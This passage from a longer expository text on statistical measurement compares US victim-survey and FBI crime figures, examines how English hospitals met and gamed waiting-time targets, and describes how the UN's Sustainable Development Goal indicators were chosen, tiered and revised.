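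Violent crime is rare enough to make the survey's estimates imprecise. In 2024, 1.45 per cent of people experienced a violent crime, so a sample of 100,000 people would contain only about 1,450 victims. The survey's rate of serious violence (rape, sexual assault, robbery and aggravated assault) was 8.9 per 1,000 people that year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7.4 to 10.4. The interval was wider than usual because the bureau gave half of the sample a new questionnaire.

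Figures for individual types of crime are even less reliable. The share of robberies that the police learned of rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 73 per cent in 2024, while the share of rapes and sexual assaults fell from 46 to 24 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant by the bureau's tests, but victims' reporting habits seldom change so much in a year, and both estimates are based on a small number of victims.

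The survey contains no homicides because interviewers cannot question murder victims. It also leaves out children under 12, people in prisons and nursing homes, homeless people and tourists (Lohr 2025, *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*). It samples households, so it also misses shoplifting and burglaries of businesses. Homeless people and prisoners probably suffer more violence than most people, so the survey likely understates the national rate of violent crime.

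People also forget minor incidents, and they may include an older one because it feels recent. The wording of the questions makes a large difference. When the bureau revised the questions in 1992–93 to help people remember, the rates of some violent crimes went up. In 2024 it tested another new questionnaire by giving the old one to a random half of the sample and the new one to the rest. The old questionnaire produced a rate of 2.0 rapes and sexual assaults per 1,000 people, and the new one 3.2. For household thefts other than burglary and vehicle theft, the old one produced a rate of 79.3 per 1,000 households, and the new one 104.6.

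Both halves covered the same country and year, so most of the difference must come from the questions. The crime analyst Jeff Asher observes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (2026) that the gap was generally larger for crimes that victims seldom report to the police. Vehicle theft is an exception, because victims report most of it and the estimate still rose from 6.3 to 8.9 per 1,000 households. The higher figures are not necessarily more accurate. Better prompts can remind people of crimes they had forgotten, but they can also encourage people to mention incidents from outside the six-month period.

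### When the two series disagreed

For 2022 the two sources gave Americans opposite news. The FBI first reported that violent crime had fallen by 2 per cent since 2021, while the survey's rate of serious violence had risen by 75 per cent. The contradiction became a political dispute. An official comparison, Remrey and Tinney's *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (2026), gives these later figures:

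| Serious violent crime | 2021 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, all crimes, per 1,000 people aged 12 or over | 5.6 | 9.8 | +75% |
| Survey, only crimes known to the police, per 1,000 people aged 12 or over | 2.9 | 4.7 | +62% |
| Police figures, per 1,000 residents | 3.8 | 4.0 | +5% |

Victims' answers do not suggest that they had stopped calling the police. About 52 per cent of serious violence came to the attention of the police in 2021 and 48 per cent in 2022, a change too small to matter much. Sampling error cannot explain the increase of 4.2 per 1,000, which is more than six times its standard error.

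The accepted explanation is that the two sources use different methods. The most important difference is that the survey assigns each crime to the year of the interview. If someone tells an interviewer in January 2022 about a robbery in August 2021, it counts towards 2022. This rarely makes much difference, but it did in 2021 because violence rose sharply in the second half of the year. When Lauritsen and Lopez moved crimes to the year they happened, the rate for 2021 rose from 4.7 to 6.1. (Their rates are lower than those in the table because they divide by the whole population, including young children.) Correcting 2021 alone would reduce the 75 per cent rise to about 35 per cent, although the figure for 2022 needs the same correction.

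The police figures also had problems. In 2021 the FBI stopped accepting data in the older format, and the share of the population living in areas with usable data fell from about 95 to 65 per cent. The FBI now warns that its estimates for 2021 are not comparable with those for other years. It also revised earlier figures in the autumn of 2024 without explaining why. The 2 per cent fall that started the argument may not have happened, since the later police series shows a slight rise.

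The sources also cover different victims, which helps explain why the police recorded 3.8 serious violent crimes per 1,000 residents in 2021 when the survey found only 2.9 that the police knew about. Unlike the survey, the police figures include murders, robberies of shops, and attacks on young children and homeless people.

None of this fully reconciles the two series. Even after matching the dates and keeping only crimes known to the police, Lauritsen and Lopez got a 2020 rate of 2.4 from the survey and 3.8 from the police. They trust long trends more, and both sources show large falls in serious violence and burglary between 1993 and 2023. But a thirty-year trend is less useful to a mayor deciding whether last year's policy worked.

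### The figures for 2025

Police figures and the national victim survey both show that crime fell in 2025. The FBI reports that the rate of violent crime fell by 9.7 per cent and the number of property offences by 12.4 per cent. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports larger falls of 25 per cent in the rate of serious violence and 19 per cent in the rate of property crime. The two results for violence are compatible, because the standard errors suggest that the true fall in the survey's rate was between about 3 and 47 per cent, a range that includes the police figure.

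The Justice Department called the survey's 25 per cent fall in violent victimization the largest since 1973, according to CBS News' *Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year* (2026). That ranking is doubtful because estimates from the new questionnaire are not comparable with those from the old one. The 25 per cent figure also excludes simple assault. With it included, the rate fell from 28.7 to 25.7 per 1,000, a change that could be due to chance.

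Only 53 per cent of eligible households took part in the survey in 2025, and a government shutdown stopped interviews in October and November. The bureau gave extra weight to interviews from the other four months of that half-year, which works well only if the missing interviews would have given similar results.

### Why a second source helps

The FBI's newer system for police data is much more detailed than its old one, with up to ten offences per incident and information about victims, weapons and times of day. But it still contains only crimes that the police know about and have chosen to record. Extra detail about those crimes cannot make up for the missing ones, as the stolen bicycles show.

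| Situation | Bicycles stolen | Thefts that owners report | Thefts that police record |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 400 | 360 |
| More owners have insurance | 1,000 | 600 | 540 |
| Officers record fewer complaints | 1,000 | 400 | 288 |
| Thieves steal fewer bicycles | 800 | 320 | 288 |

The police total falls from 360 to 288 whether officers record fewer complaints or thieves steal fewer bicycles. Even a perfect description of each of the 288 thefts would not show which had happened. A survey of owners could, because they would describe a fifth fewer thefts if thieves had stolen fewer bicycles, but the same number if only police recording had changed. The survey could also show that insurance had raised the police total, because owners would describe as many thefts as before but say they had reported more of them. A real survey would give only approximate answers.

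The comparison works because the errors have different causes. A police chief who wants better figures can pressure officers but cannot change what victims tell the Census Bureau, and a victim's poor memory does not alter police records. Agreement between the two sources proves little when both have the same weakness. For example, a woman whose husband beats her may hide it both from the police and from an interviewer who visits her home.

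Surveys can become targets too. Campbell expected that if governments used opinion surveys to judge local services, political organisations would campaign for particular answers. The victim survey has probably avoided this partly because its sample is too small to rate the police in most cities, which also makes it of little use to a city that wants to measure its own crime. The bureau has published estimates for the 22 largest states, but only by combining three years of interviews.

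The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supporting Statement for National Crime Victimization Survey* puts the survey's cost at $61.6 million for the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it for the Census Bureau's work. The plan was for about 227,000 interviews averaging 36 minutes, which works out at roughly $270 each. The Bureau of Justice Statistics argues that interviewing only once or twice a year would cost more, because interviewers would need retraining each time.

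The survey's results also come out later than the police figures. In August 2026 the FBI published its figures for 2025 and preliminary ones for the first half of 2026. Its director, Kash Patel, presented the 2025 figures as proof of the "great work" of the FBI and its partners. The survey's preliminary estimates for 2025 did not appear until October, and the final ones are due in 2027.

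## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

English hospitals provide a severe test of Marilyn Strathern's version of Goodhart's law, which says that any measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. From 2001 the government judged hospitals in large part by how long their patients waited, published the results and put managers' jobs at risk. The hospitals produced most of the figures themselves, much as police forces produce their own clearance rates. Some hospitals falsified their records, and one met a target in a way that caused patients to lose their sight. But waits also became much shorter, and there is good evidence that one of the targets saved lives.

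### Stars and sackings

The National Health Service (NHS) is mostly free to patients, but they have often had to wait a long time for treatment. In the early 1990s some waited more than two years to be admitted to hospital. Tony Blair's Labour government wanted to end such delays, and in 2001 it began to publish yearly ratings of NHS trusts, from zero to three stars. Trusts are the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other local services. The ratings drew on about 50 kinds of targets, but a small group of key targets mattered most. Managers of trusts with poor ratings could lose their jobs, while successful trusts gained more independence. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls this system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet planning.

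Accident and emergency (A&E) departments had to admit, transfer or discharge a set share of patients within four hours of arrival, and that share rose in steps to 98 per cent. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75 per cent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The longest permitted wait for planned treatment, such as a hip replacement, fell from 18 months in March 2001 to six months in December 2005.

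The reported figures improved quickly. The share of A&E patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23 per cent in 2002 to 5.3 per cent in the spring of 2004, although more people were using A&E. Ambulance trusts had the eight-minute target from 1996, but in 1999–2000 some still met it for only about 40 per cent of the most urgent calls. After the target began to count towards trusts' star ratings in 2002–03, even the slowest trust reported meeting it for nearly 70 per cent of these calls. The target had not changed, so the improvement, whether real or false, probably came from the new pressure to meet it.

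### How trusts gamed the targets

Some of the reported improvement in ambulance response times was false. Government inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their times to bring them under eight minutes. Trusts also decided which calls counted as life-threatening. Some put less than 10 per cent of emergency calls in this category and others more than 50 per cent, a range that real differences between places could hardly explain. Some trusts allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, which would have made the average response faster but left people in villages waiting longer.

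Hospitals used various tactics to meet waiting-time targets. Doctors told the British Medical Association that managers drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them within the four-hour target, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Hospitals also had 12 hours to find a bed for an emergency patient, and some met this target by putting trolleys in hallways and classifying them as beds.

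In the most harmful case that Bevan and Hood report, a hospital had to shorten the wait for a first appointment with an eye specialist, and it did so by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the true number is probably higher. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect when an employer rewards only one of two tasks. The hospital falsified no records, so an auditor who checked the waiting times would have found them correct.

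Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the national improvement was false, because nobody audited the figures systematically. They had to rely on inquiries, spot checks and surveys. In the studies they cite, between 7 and 33 per cent of trusts had gamed a target. The 7 per cent figure comes from spot checks of waiting lists in 2002, which found deliberate misreporting at three of 41 trusts.

### Detecting gaming from a distribution

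The pattern of recorded times exposed misreporting by the ambulance trusts. After about the sixth minute, ambulances reach fewer patients in each successive minute, and neither traffic nor distance would cause a sudden change at the eighth. A graph of accurately recorded times should therefore slope down with some random bumps, a pattern that Bevan and Hood call "noisy decline". In the suspect trusts, the graph had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it.

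For example, imagine a trust that answers 1,000 urgent calls and reaches 700 of them within eight minutes, which is five percentage points short of the target. An investigator fits a smooth curve to the recorded times well away from eight minutes, extends the curve across the gap, and compares it with the record:

| Response time | Calls expected from the curve | Calls recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 minutes | 100 | 100 |
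| 7–8 minutes | 90 | 140 |
| 8–9 minutes | 80 | 30 |
| 9–10 minutes | 70 | 70 |

The record has 50 more calls than expected just under the eight-minute limit and 50 fewer just over it. Someone has probably moved those 50 calls under the limit, and the trust now reports exactly 75 per cent. If the crews had become faster, the whole curve would have shifted towards shorter times, without a gap just after eight minutes.

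A spike can also occur without cheating, however. A&E waits also bunch just before four hours, but A&E staff can watch the clock and speed up a decision, and hospital software warns them when a patient has waited three hours. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, tried to distinguish faster decisions from false records. In honest records, waiting times should end in each digit from 0 to 9 about equally often, whereas people who invent times tend to favour some digits. By this test, staff had miscoded less than 1 per cent of the records. They also point out that 23 per cent of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points in 2011–12, although a little more cheating would have spared them fines and bad publicity. Staff could pass the digit test by varying the false times, but hospitals that could cheat so easily would hardly have accepted the fines.

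### England compared with Scotland

Waits might have fallen without any targets, because the government was also spending more on the NHS. Scotland offers a comparison because it had much the same health policy as England until 1999, when it gained control of its own health service. It kept a 12-month guarantee for planned treatment, but did not publish each hospital's waits or punish managers for long ones.

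Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, subtracted the change in Scottish waits between 1997–99 and 2000–04 from the change in English waits. The difference is the effect of the English policy, provided that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend, as they had before 1999. By this method, the policy cut the share of patients waiting more than six months by about 20 per cent, more than nine months by 35 per cent and more than a year by 60 per cent. The estimates are smaller but still significant after adjustment for spending or staff numbers. The comparison cannot separate the effects of targets, publicity and penalties.

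Propper and colleagues had to correct the published Scottish figures before using them, because the figures left out patients who had postponed their treatment, patients whom doctors considered a low priority, and several other groups. In December 2002 almost 109,000 people were waiting, but the published figures covered fewer than 79,000. The published figures for early 2004 showed hardly anyone waiting more than nine months. With the missing patients included, the share was over 10 per cent. Scotland's weak penalties had evidently not guaranteed a trustworthy measure. The researchers also used hospital discharge records, which neither government used to monitor its targets, and found a similar improvement in England.

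A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), examined whether the shorter waits had harmed other patients. Relative to Scotland, the average English wait fell by 13 days, and the wait that only a tenth of patients exceeded fell by 55 days. English hospitals achieved this partly by admitting 11 per cent more patients for planned treatment. They did not admit fewer emergency patients or send people home sooner. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland, and the death rate after heart attacks fell by 2.1 points. The targets may not have caused these falls, because death rates in English hospitals did not vary with the pressure from the targets. But the study found no sign that the targets had increased deaths.

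Hospitals under pressure manipulated their lists. They could suspend patients whom they judged unready for treatment, or remove them from the list, and neither group counted towards the target. For each additional percentage point in the share of patients about to exceed the limit, suspensions rose by about 2 per cent and removals by about 2.5 per cent. Propper and colleagues think this was either proper upkeep of the lists or too small to affect average results. They concede that the death rates they studied cover only patients whom hospitals treated, so any harm to people removed from the lists would not appear.

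### The four-hour limit and deaths

*Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) dates the last star ratings to July 2005, but the four-hour limit stayed in place after that. By 2011–12 a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice what it earned from an average A&E visit.

Gruber and colleagues had no untreated group for comparison because every major A&E department in England had the same limit and nobody had collected good data before it began. They estimated the limit's effect from the bunching instead. They took 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, fitted a curve to waits shorter than three hours or longer than 400 minutes, and used it to estimate how long the patients in between would have waited without the limit. Those patients left A&E 21 minutes sooner on average. Those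 whom the limit moved from above four hours to below it left 59 minutes sooner.

Deaths were harder to study because patients who need longer in A&E are often sicker. Moving some of them below four hours would raise the death rate among patients who leave within that time, even if their care stayed the same. Gruber and colleagues calculated the death rate that this change in the mix of patients alone would produce. The actual 30-day rate was 0.4 percentage points lower, a fall of 14 per cent. The one-year rate fell by 3.1 per cent.

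This result depends on doctors not having picked unusually healthy patients to hurry through. The patients they moved were about the same age as other late patients and equally likely to have arrived by ambulance. Their medical histories were slightly worse, which would make the estimated benefit too small. The doctors may still have noticed signs of illness that are not in the records. The method also holds staffing and equipment constant, so it measures the effect of the deadline and not of everything hospitals did to prepare for it.

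The deadline distorted medical decisions too. Doctors admitted 12 per cent more of the affected patients, and these extra admissions involved so little treatment that most seem to have been made just to meet the deadline. They still raised the cost of treating these patients by about 5 per cent. Faster care probably saved the lives, because deaths fell most for the diagnoses where waits fell most. Hospitals with crowded wards admitted fewer extra patients, but their patients benefited just as much. Gruber and colleagues estimate the cost at $43,000 for each year of life gained, if the benefit lasts only a year.

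### Why gaming did not ruin the measures

These findings are compatible. Bevan and Hood show that many trusts gamed the targets and that some patients suffered, while the economists show that the average patient waited less and was no more likely to die. Strathern's wording is too strong for the four-hour limit and the limits on planned treatment, but neither group of economists studied the ambulance standard, where the falsification was most blatant.

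The four-hour limit worked partly because time in A&E is close to what patients care about: they dislike waiting, and delay can kill them. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED* describes a study of more than 5 million patients in England, which found one extra death for every 82 people admitted six to eight hours after arrival. A doctor who hurried to meet the deadline usually helped the patient as well, whereas in the example of the worker with ten hours, time spent on the number achieved nothing else.

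Outside data could also have exposed much of the cheating. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of A&E patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients said so in a national survey. The survey figure was up from 69 per cent two years earlier, which supports the claim of real progress. Patients may misjudge a wait, but such a large gap between the survey and the hospitals' reports deserved an investigation. The government had no routine way of following up such gaps, and Bevan and Hood suspect that it preferred not to look. They wanted independent audits of the data, unannounced inspections and some uncertainty about what the government would measure and when.

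The evidence on unmeasured care is weaker. Death rates would rise if neglect killed many patients, but they would not reflect the harm to the 25 patients who lost their sight. Bevan and Hood also cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its intensive care. The targets apparently did not cause a general decline in care, but they may have caused non-fatal harm that nobody measured.

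### The four-hour standard in 2026

Hospitals now miss the four-hour standard by a wide margin. The government lowered it from 98 to 95 per cent in 2010. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026), the NHS last met it in 2013–14, with 95.7 per cent. The figure fell to 70.8 per cent in 2022–23 and recovered only to 74.9 per cent by 2025–26. Hospitals evidently could not or would not falsify enough records to hide the fall of 25 percentage points between 2013–14 and 2022–23.

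The 95 per cent standard remains in the NHS Constitution, but since 2023 the service has worked towards lower interim targets, the latest being 85 per cent by 2028–29. The government has also promised that by 2029 patients will again wait no more than 18 weeks for planned treatment, a limit that OHE, a health economics research organisation, dates to 2008. In September 2025 the government began publishing league tables of trusts. Health Policy Insight, a commentary site, calls this a return to "targets and terror", and notes that the government is also halving the local bodies that plan NHS care. The Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) warns that comparisons with Scotland and Wales have become increasingly difficult, so researchers will find the effects harder to judge this time.

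Officials can also make a weak result look better by choosing which number to report. The headline of NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers within four hours* (2026) uses a count, which can rise just because more people come. If visits grow from 1,000 to 1,100 and 75 per cent of patients still leave on time, the count rises from 750 to 825 although the service is no faster. When NHS England celebrated better hospital performance that November, Lister (2026) objected in *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand* that the improvement was very small.

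The four-hour clock stops when a patient is admitted. The National Audit Office found that national data still do not adequately show whether patients then get the right treatment at the right time, or why hospitals are slow to discharge them.

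## How the indicators for the Sustainable Development Goals were chosen

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 aims for the whole world, such as ending poverty and protecting the oceans, which all 193 members of the United Nations (UN) adopted in September 2015 and hope to reach by 2030. Diplomats divided them into 169 targets, most of which have no number attached, unlike the four-hour target for English hospitals. Statisticians then had to find indicators for the targets, without any power to change the wording. The American social reports of the 1970s had the opposite problem, because they had indicators but no agreed goals.

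### From eight goals to seventeen

The SDGs replaced the Millennium Development Goals, which ran until 2015 and mainly concerned poverty, health and schooling in poorer countries. UN staff compiled those goals in 2001 from agreements that governments had reached at conferences in the 1990s. There were eight goals, 21 targets and 60 indicators, and international agencies led the group responsible for the indicators. With few exceptions, a target made the list only if it already had an agreed indicator and solid data. This made progress fairly easy to follow, but the list left out much of what governments had promised in their Millennium Declaration of 2000. Many national statistical offices also felt that the agencies had imposed the list on them.

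Governments therefore negotiated the SDGs themselves, in talks that lasted from 2012 to 2015 and involved thousands of people. The Inter-agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs), which later chose the indicators, describes in *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026) how statisticians tried to influence the targets. They wrote 29 notes on measurement for the negotiators, and in June 2014 they matched possible indicators to the draft targets. They also asked for targets with a realistic number and a deadline. But they had no formal part in the negotiations and often had to answer requests at short notice, and most of the final targets still had no number.

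In December 2014, with the targets almost settled, the negotiators asked for a preliminary list of indicators by March 2015. Statisticians collected 304 candidates, mostly from international agencies. Statistical offices in 70 countries then graded each candidate from A to C on whether countries could produce the data, whether the indicator was suitable, and whether it was relevant to the target.

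### Nine months to choose

The UN Statistical Commission, where national chief statisticians meet, set up the expert group in March 2015. Its 27 members came from national statistical offices, while international agencies, campaigners and academics could attend only as observers. The group first met in June 2015 and had to deliver a complete framework by March 2016. Between August and December it held three public consultations and received more than 12,000 comments.

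The group originally wanted one indicator per target. *Measuring the Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (MacFeely, 2020) calls this absurd for targets that combine unrelated aims. One target, for example, covers both developing measures of progress beyond gross domestic product and helping poorer countries improve their statistics. MacFeely, a statistician who then worked for a UN agency, thinks measuring all 169 targets properly would take about 500 indicators, whereas the group's first list had 230.

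Statisticians also had to decide what the targets meant. To measure anything "sustainable", they had to decide whether the word referred to the environment, the economy or society. For a target on illicit financial flows, they had to decide whether to include multinational companies that shift their profits abroad. MacFeely concludes that the indicators define the goals as well as measure them. A legislature that ordered an agency to count "serious harm" from AI without defining the term would leave the agency to make a similar political choice.

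Governments, international agencies and campaigners also influenced the choice of indicators. The IAEG-SDGs acknowledges that some governments instructed their own statisticians to oppose sensitive indicators. Some international agencies lobbied national ministries to support indicators whose methods the group doubted. Campaigners helped to get an indicator for deaths in armed conflicts onto the list.

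In March 2016, more than 80 countries said they were dissatisfied with the first list of indicators, according to Adams, Bissio and Judd in *Measuring Accountability*. The Statistical Commission approved it anyway as a "practical starting point". The UN General Assembly adopted a revised version with 232 indicators in July 2017.

### Three tiers, later two

Many of the chosen indicators had no agreed method, so the expert group sorted the whole list into three tiers. A Tier I indicator has a clear concept and an internationally established method, and countries regularly produce the data. Those countries must include at least half of the countries and at least half of the population in every region where the indicator is relevant. A Tier II indicator also has a clear concept and an established method, but countries do not regularly produce the data. Tier III was for indicators that had no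 established method.

The table shows how the number of indicators in each tier changed. The counts for 2016 and 2018 are from MacFeely, and the latest counts are from IAEG-SDGs' *Tier Classification for Global SDG Indicators* (2026).

| Date | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Parts in different tiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 81 | 57 | 88 | 4 | 230 |
| December 2018 | 101 | 84 | 41 | 6 | 232 |
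| December 2019 | 116 | 92 | 20 | 4 | 232 |
| December 2020 | 130 | 97 | 0 | 4 | 231 |
| March 2026 | 165 | 61 | 0 | 8 | 234 |

In 2016, 50 per cent of the environmental indicators had no established method, compared with 28 per cent of the other indicators. By May 2019, these shares had fallen to 26 and 7 per cent. Many statistical offices had little experience with environmental data, though most had counted births, deaths and wages for decades.

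To move an indicator out of Tier III, the international agency responsible for it had to submit a method, show that national statistical offices had helped to develop it, and test it in countries from different regions. For an indicator on migration policy, two agencies held 11 consultations with almost 300 participants and sent a pilot survey to 30 countries. Ten countries replied, and the expert group moved the indicator to Tier II in November 2018. Its data come from a questionnaire in which governments assess their own migration policies. The tiers are based on an indicator's method and data supply, but an indicator can do well on both and still have poor construct validity.

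Once an indicator has a method, its tier depends on how much data is available. The expert group checks the global database every year, and indicators can move up or down a tier. In 2019 the group found 15 indicators ready to move from Tier II to Tier I and three that no longer had enough data for Tier I, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2019).

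An indicator can qualify for Tier I even if, in a region of ten equally populous countries, five report nothing. The data can also be infrequent. The Center for Global Development found that four indicators with data from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, had only one figure for each country, including those for child marriage and child labour. MacFeely cites World Bank researchers who estimated in 2019 that only 19 per cent of the data required for the whole framework were available.

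The expert group wanted to empty Tier III by March 2020. Of the 20 indicators left in December 2019, three were nearly ready. Work on the other 17 had stalled, or no agency had taken responsibility for them, so the group proposed to replace, revise or delete them. IAEG-SDGs credit the end of Tier III to collaboration between agencies, countries and experts. That is accurate for most of the 88 indicators in the tier in 2016, but the last 17 left it because the group changed or dropped them.

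### Temporary proxies

While agencies were still developing methods, the Statistical Commission asked the expert group whether existing indicators could serve as temporary proxies. According to IAEG-SDGs' *Global Proxies for Tier III Indicators*, the group identified the targets that most needed proxies and asked custodian agencies whether each candidate had an agreed method and data. The need was greatest for the goals on climate and the oceans. The Global Policy Forum (2019) reports that the group submitted its proxies in March 2019, along with 37 possible additional indicators.

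A temporary proxy is better than no information, but it can reduce the pressure to develop a better indicator. Many of the permanent indicators are also much like proxies. MacFeely points out that statisticians designed very few of them for the SDGs and that most are recycled from other uses. A recycled indicator may still be good, but users need to know its original purpose.

### Custodian agencies and the countries they describe

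Nearly every indicator has a custodian agency, an international body that develops the method, collects data from countries and calculates world totals. The World Health Organization, for example, is the custodian for maternal deaths. The indicator for poverty in all its dimensions, such as poor housing and lack of schooling, is an exception. The World Bank objected to combining the dimensions in one index, and countries objected to a single global definition. Each country now uses its own definition and acts as its own custodian, which won countries' support but makes the results hard to compare.

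Custodians often adjust national figures to make them comparable, or estimate figures that a country has not produced. Development Initiatives' *Is the SDG monitoring framework broken?* (2023) found that only 44 per cent of the 194 indicators with data for 2019 relied mainly on figures from countries. It also compared Malaysia's own health statistics with those in the global database. For deaths of children under five per 1,000 births, the two sources gave these rates:

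| Source | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's statistics department | 8.8 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| Global SDG database (UNICEF estimate) | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

Malaysia's figures show a fall of more than a fifth in two years, while UNICEF's show a slight rise. The difference does not prove that either source is wrong. An estimate that smooths out sudden changes might miss a real improvement, and a national series might miss some deaths. But a health minister checking whether the country was making progress would get opposite answers from the two sources.

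Since 2017, the Statistical Commission has strongly recommended that agencies use national data and consult countries fully about any adjustments. The IAEG-SDGs reports that agencies have done this unevenly. Some disagreements have delayed publication, and some countries have not responded to requests to check their data, in some cases because a mailing list was out of date.

A country's own statisticians may notice errors that an international agency would miss, but they may also work for a government that dislikes an accurate figure. MacFeely argues that unofficial data may be better for targets on bribery and corruption, where official figures may be missing or untrustworthy. If the national figure and the agency's estimate were published side by side, with the reasons for any difference, neither the government nor the agency would alone decide which figure is accepted.

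### The reviews of 2020 and 2025

The General Assembly provided for two comprehensive reviews of the indicators. For the first, the expert group invited proposals in 2019 and received 251. It would consider only indicators with an agreed method and available data, and it wanted to keep the number of indicators about the same. It settled on 36 major changes: 14 replacements, eight revisions, eight additions and six deletions. The Statistical Commission approved them in March 2020, according to IISD's *UN Statistical Commission Adopts 36 Changes to SDG Indicators* (2020).

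Some of these changes brought the indicators closer to the outcomes. The climate goal had an indicator that counted countries with climate plans but none that measured greenhouse gas emissions, so the group added total emissions per year. It also deleted a count of agreements on scientific cooperation, which measured activity rather than results.

Other changes made the indicators easier to measure but less meaningful. One target asks rich countries to help poorer ones strengthen their scientific and technological capacity for sustainable consumption and production. The group replaced an indicator of support for research with the amount of renewable power that developing countries have installed per person. A country could raise that figure by installing imported solar panels, without training any scientists.

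For the second review, the expert group required data for at least 40 per cent of countries and of the population across the relevant regions. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal Indicators* (2024), 68 proposals led to 11 changes: two replacements, six revisions and three additions. In adult education, the literacy rate replaced the share of people who reached a fixed level of proficiency in both reading and arithmetic. More countries can probably report the literacy rate, but it does not measure arithmetic.

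Tourism illustrates how both reviews worked. The SDGs include a target to promote sustainable tourism that creates jobs and supports local culture. The original list included an indicator for the share of tourism jobs in sustainable tourism, but the World Tourism Organization had not found an accepted way to measure it. In 2019 the expert group considered two alternatives, the number of tourism employees and the industry's energy use. It rejected energy use because the indicator had no established method, and employment because it would nearly duplicate an existing indicator of tourism's share of the economy. It then deleted the original indicator. Caribbean countries, which depend heavily on tourism, threatened to withhold approval of the whole package before grudgingly accepting it.

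In 2025 the number of people employed in tourism was added to the framework after all. A task team of 13 countries and five organisations had supported it, partly because many countries already had the data. The target's aim of creating jobs now has an indicator, but that indicator doesn't show whether the tourism is sustainable. It would also rise if a developer built a hotel on a protected beach.

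The first review also left one target without an indicator. The target is to help the least developed countries construct sustainable buildings from local materials, and nobody had found a workable measure. The second review added aid for urban infrastructure as the indicator, which covers roads and drains as well as buildings, whatever their materials. In October 2025 it was one of only two indicators without data in the global database, according to the United Nations' *Joint report of the Inter-agency and Expert Group on Sustainable Development Goal* (2025), although agencies expected to submit the figures by December.

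The group kept some indicators that were hard to measure. Existing indicators with data for less than 30 per cent of countries stayed in the set, but the group warned that if reporting had not improved by 2030, countries might not consider them a priority or might find them too complex and expensive.

### What the expert group and its critics concluded

The expert group's review of March 2026 calls the framework "on balance, a major achievement". Many of its 26 contributors had helped to establish the framework, so the review's criticisms deserve more weight than its praise. The main evidence of success is the growth of a database from 330,000 records in 2016 to more than 3 million in 2025. People can now look up more data, but the number of records measures only output, and the review concedes that pressure to produce data often took priority over quality and usefulness.

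IAEG-SDGs also call the framework "overly complex for many countries to implement". They cite a 2020 finding by Gennari and D'Orazio that only about 30 per cent of the targets include an explicit numerical level to reach. For many of the other targets, an indicator can show whether conditions are improving but not whether they have improved enough. Often there are too few data to show even whether conditions are improving. For the goals on gender equality, cities, climate, and peace and justice, less than 30 per cent of the required data include at least two figures since 2015, the minimum for a trend.

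The review recommends a smaller set of global indicators, with additional ones for particular subjects and countries. It also recommends giving statisticians a formal role before diplomats settle the targets. Development Initiatives note that the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a body of experts set up by the UN secretary-general, had already recommended a list of only 100 indicators in 2015 because national statistical offices could not be expected to report on more. With 169 targets, a list of 100 would have worked only if some indicators covered several targets or governments accepted that some targets would have no indicator. The expert group acknowledges that governments might also use a shorter list to avoid embarrassing subjects.

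Adams and colleagues object that the group limited the list to indicators for which countries had data or could obtain them. As a result, many targets have an indicator for only one of their elements, and this can distort what the whole target means. The available data clearly did influence the choice, but they cannot explain the original list on their own, since more than a third of its indicators had no established method. Adams and colleagues themselves give an example that points to politics. Most countries already had data for the Gini index, which measures inequality across the whole range of incomes, yet the first list left it out. (The 2020 review brought it in as part of another indicator.)

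Their criticism applies better to the two reviews, in which the group refused to consider new indicators that lacked data. The rule kept statistical offices from promising figures they could not produce, but it also favoured subjects that somebody had already paid to measure.

### Paying for the data

Governments and agencies expected more money for statistics after they adopted the SDGs, but most of it never came. IAEG-SDGs cite one early estimate of $1 billion a year for monitoring the goals, and another of $2.8 billion to $3 billion a year for producing the Tier I and Tier II indicators in 144 low- and middle-income countries. The estimates may cover different costs, but both were well above the aid available for statistics, which MacFeely puts at $541 million, or about 0.3 per cent of all official development aid. In its review, the expert group admits that such estimates did not necessarily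 affect which indicators it selected.

Many of the figures on women and children in poorer countries depended heavily on one donor. Since 1984 the US government had been the main funder of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which helped national statistical offices interview families about births, child deaths, contraception and domestic violence. In February 2025 it ended its support as part of wider cuts to foreign aid. The Gates Foundation later provided interim funding so that some surveys already under way could continue. UNICEF runs household surveys that include some of the same questions, but neither these surveys nor the interim funding is a full replacement.

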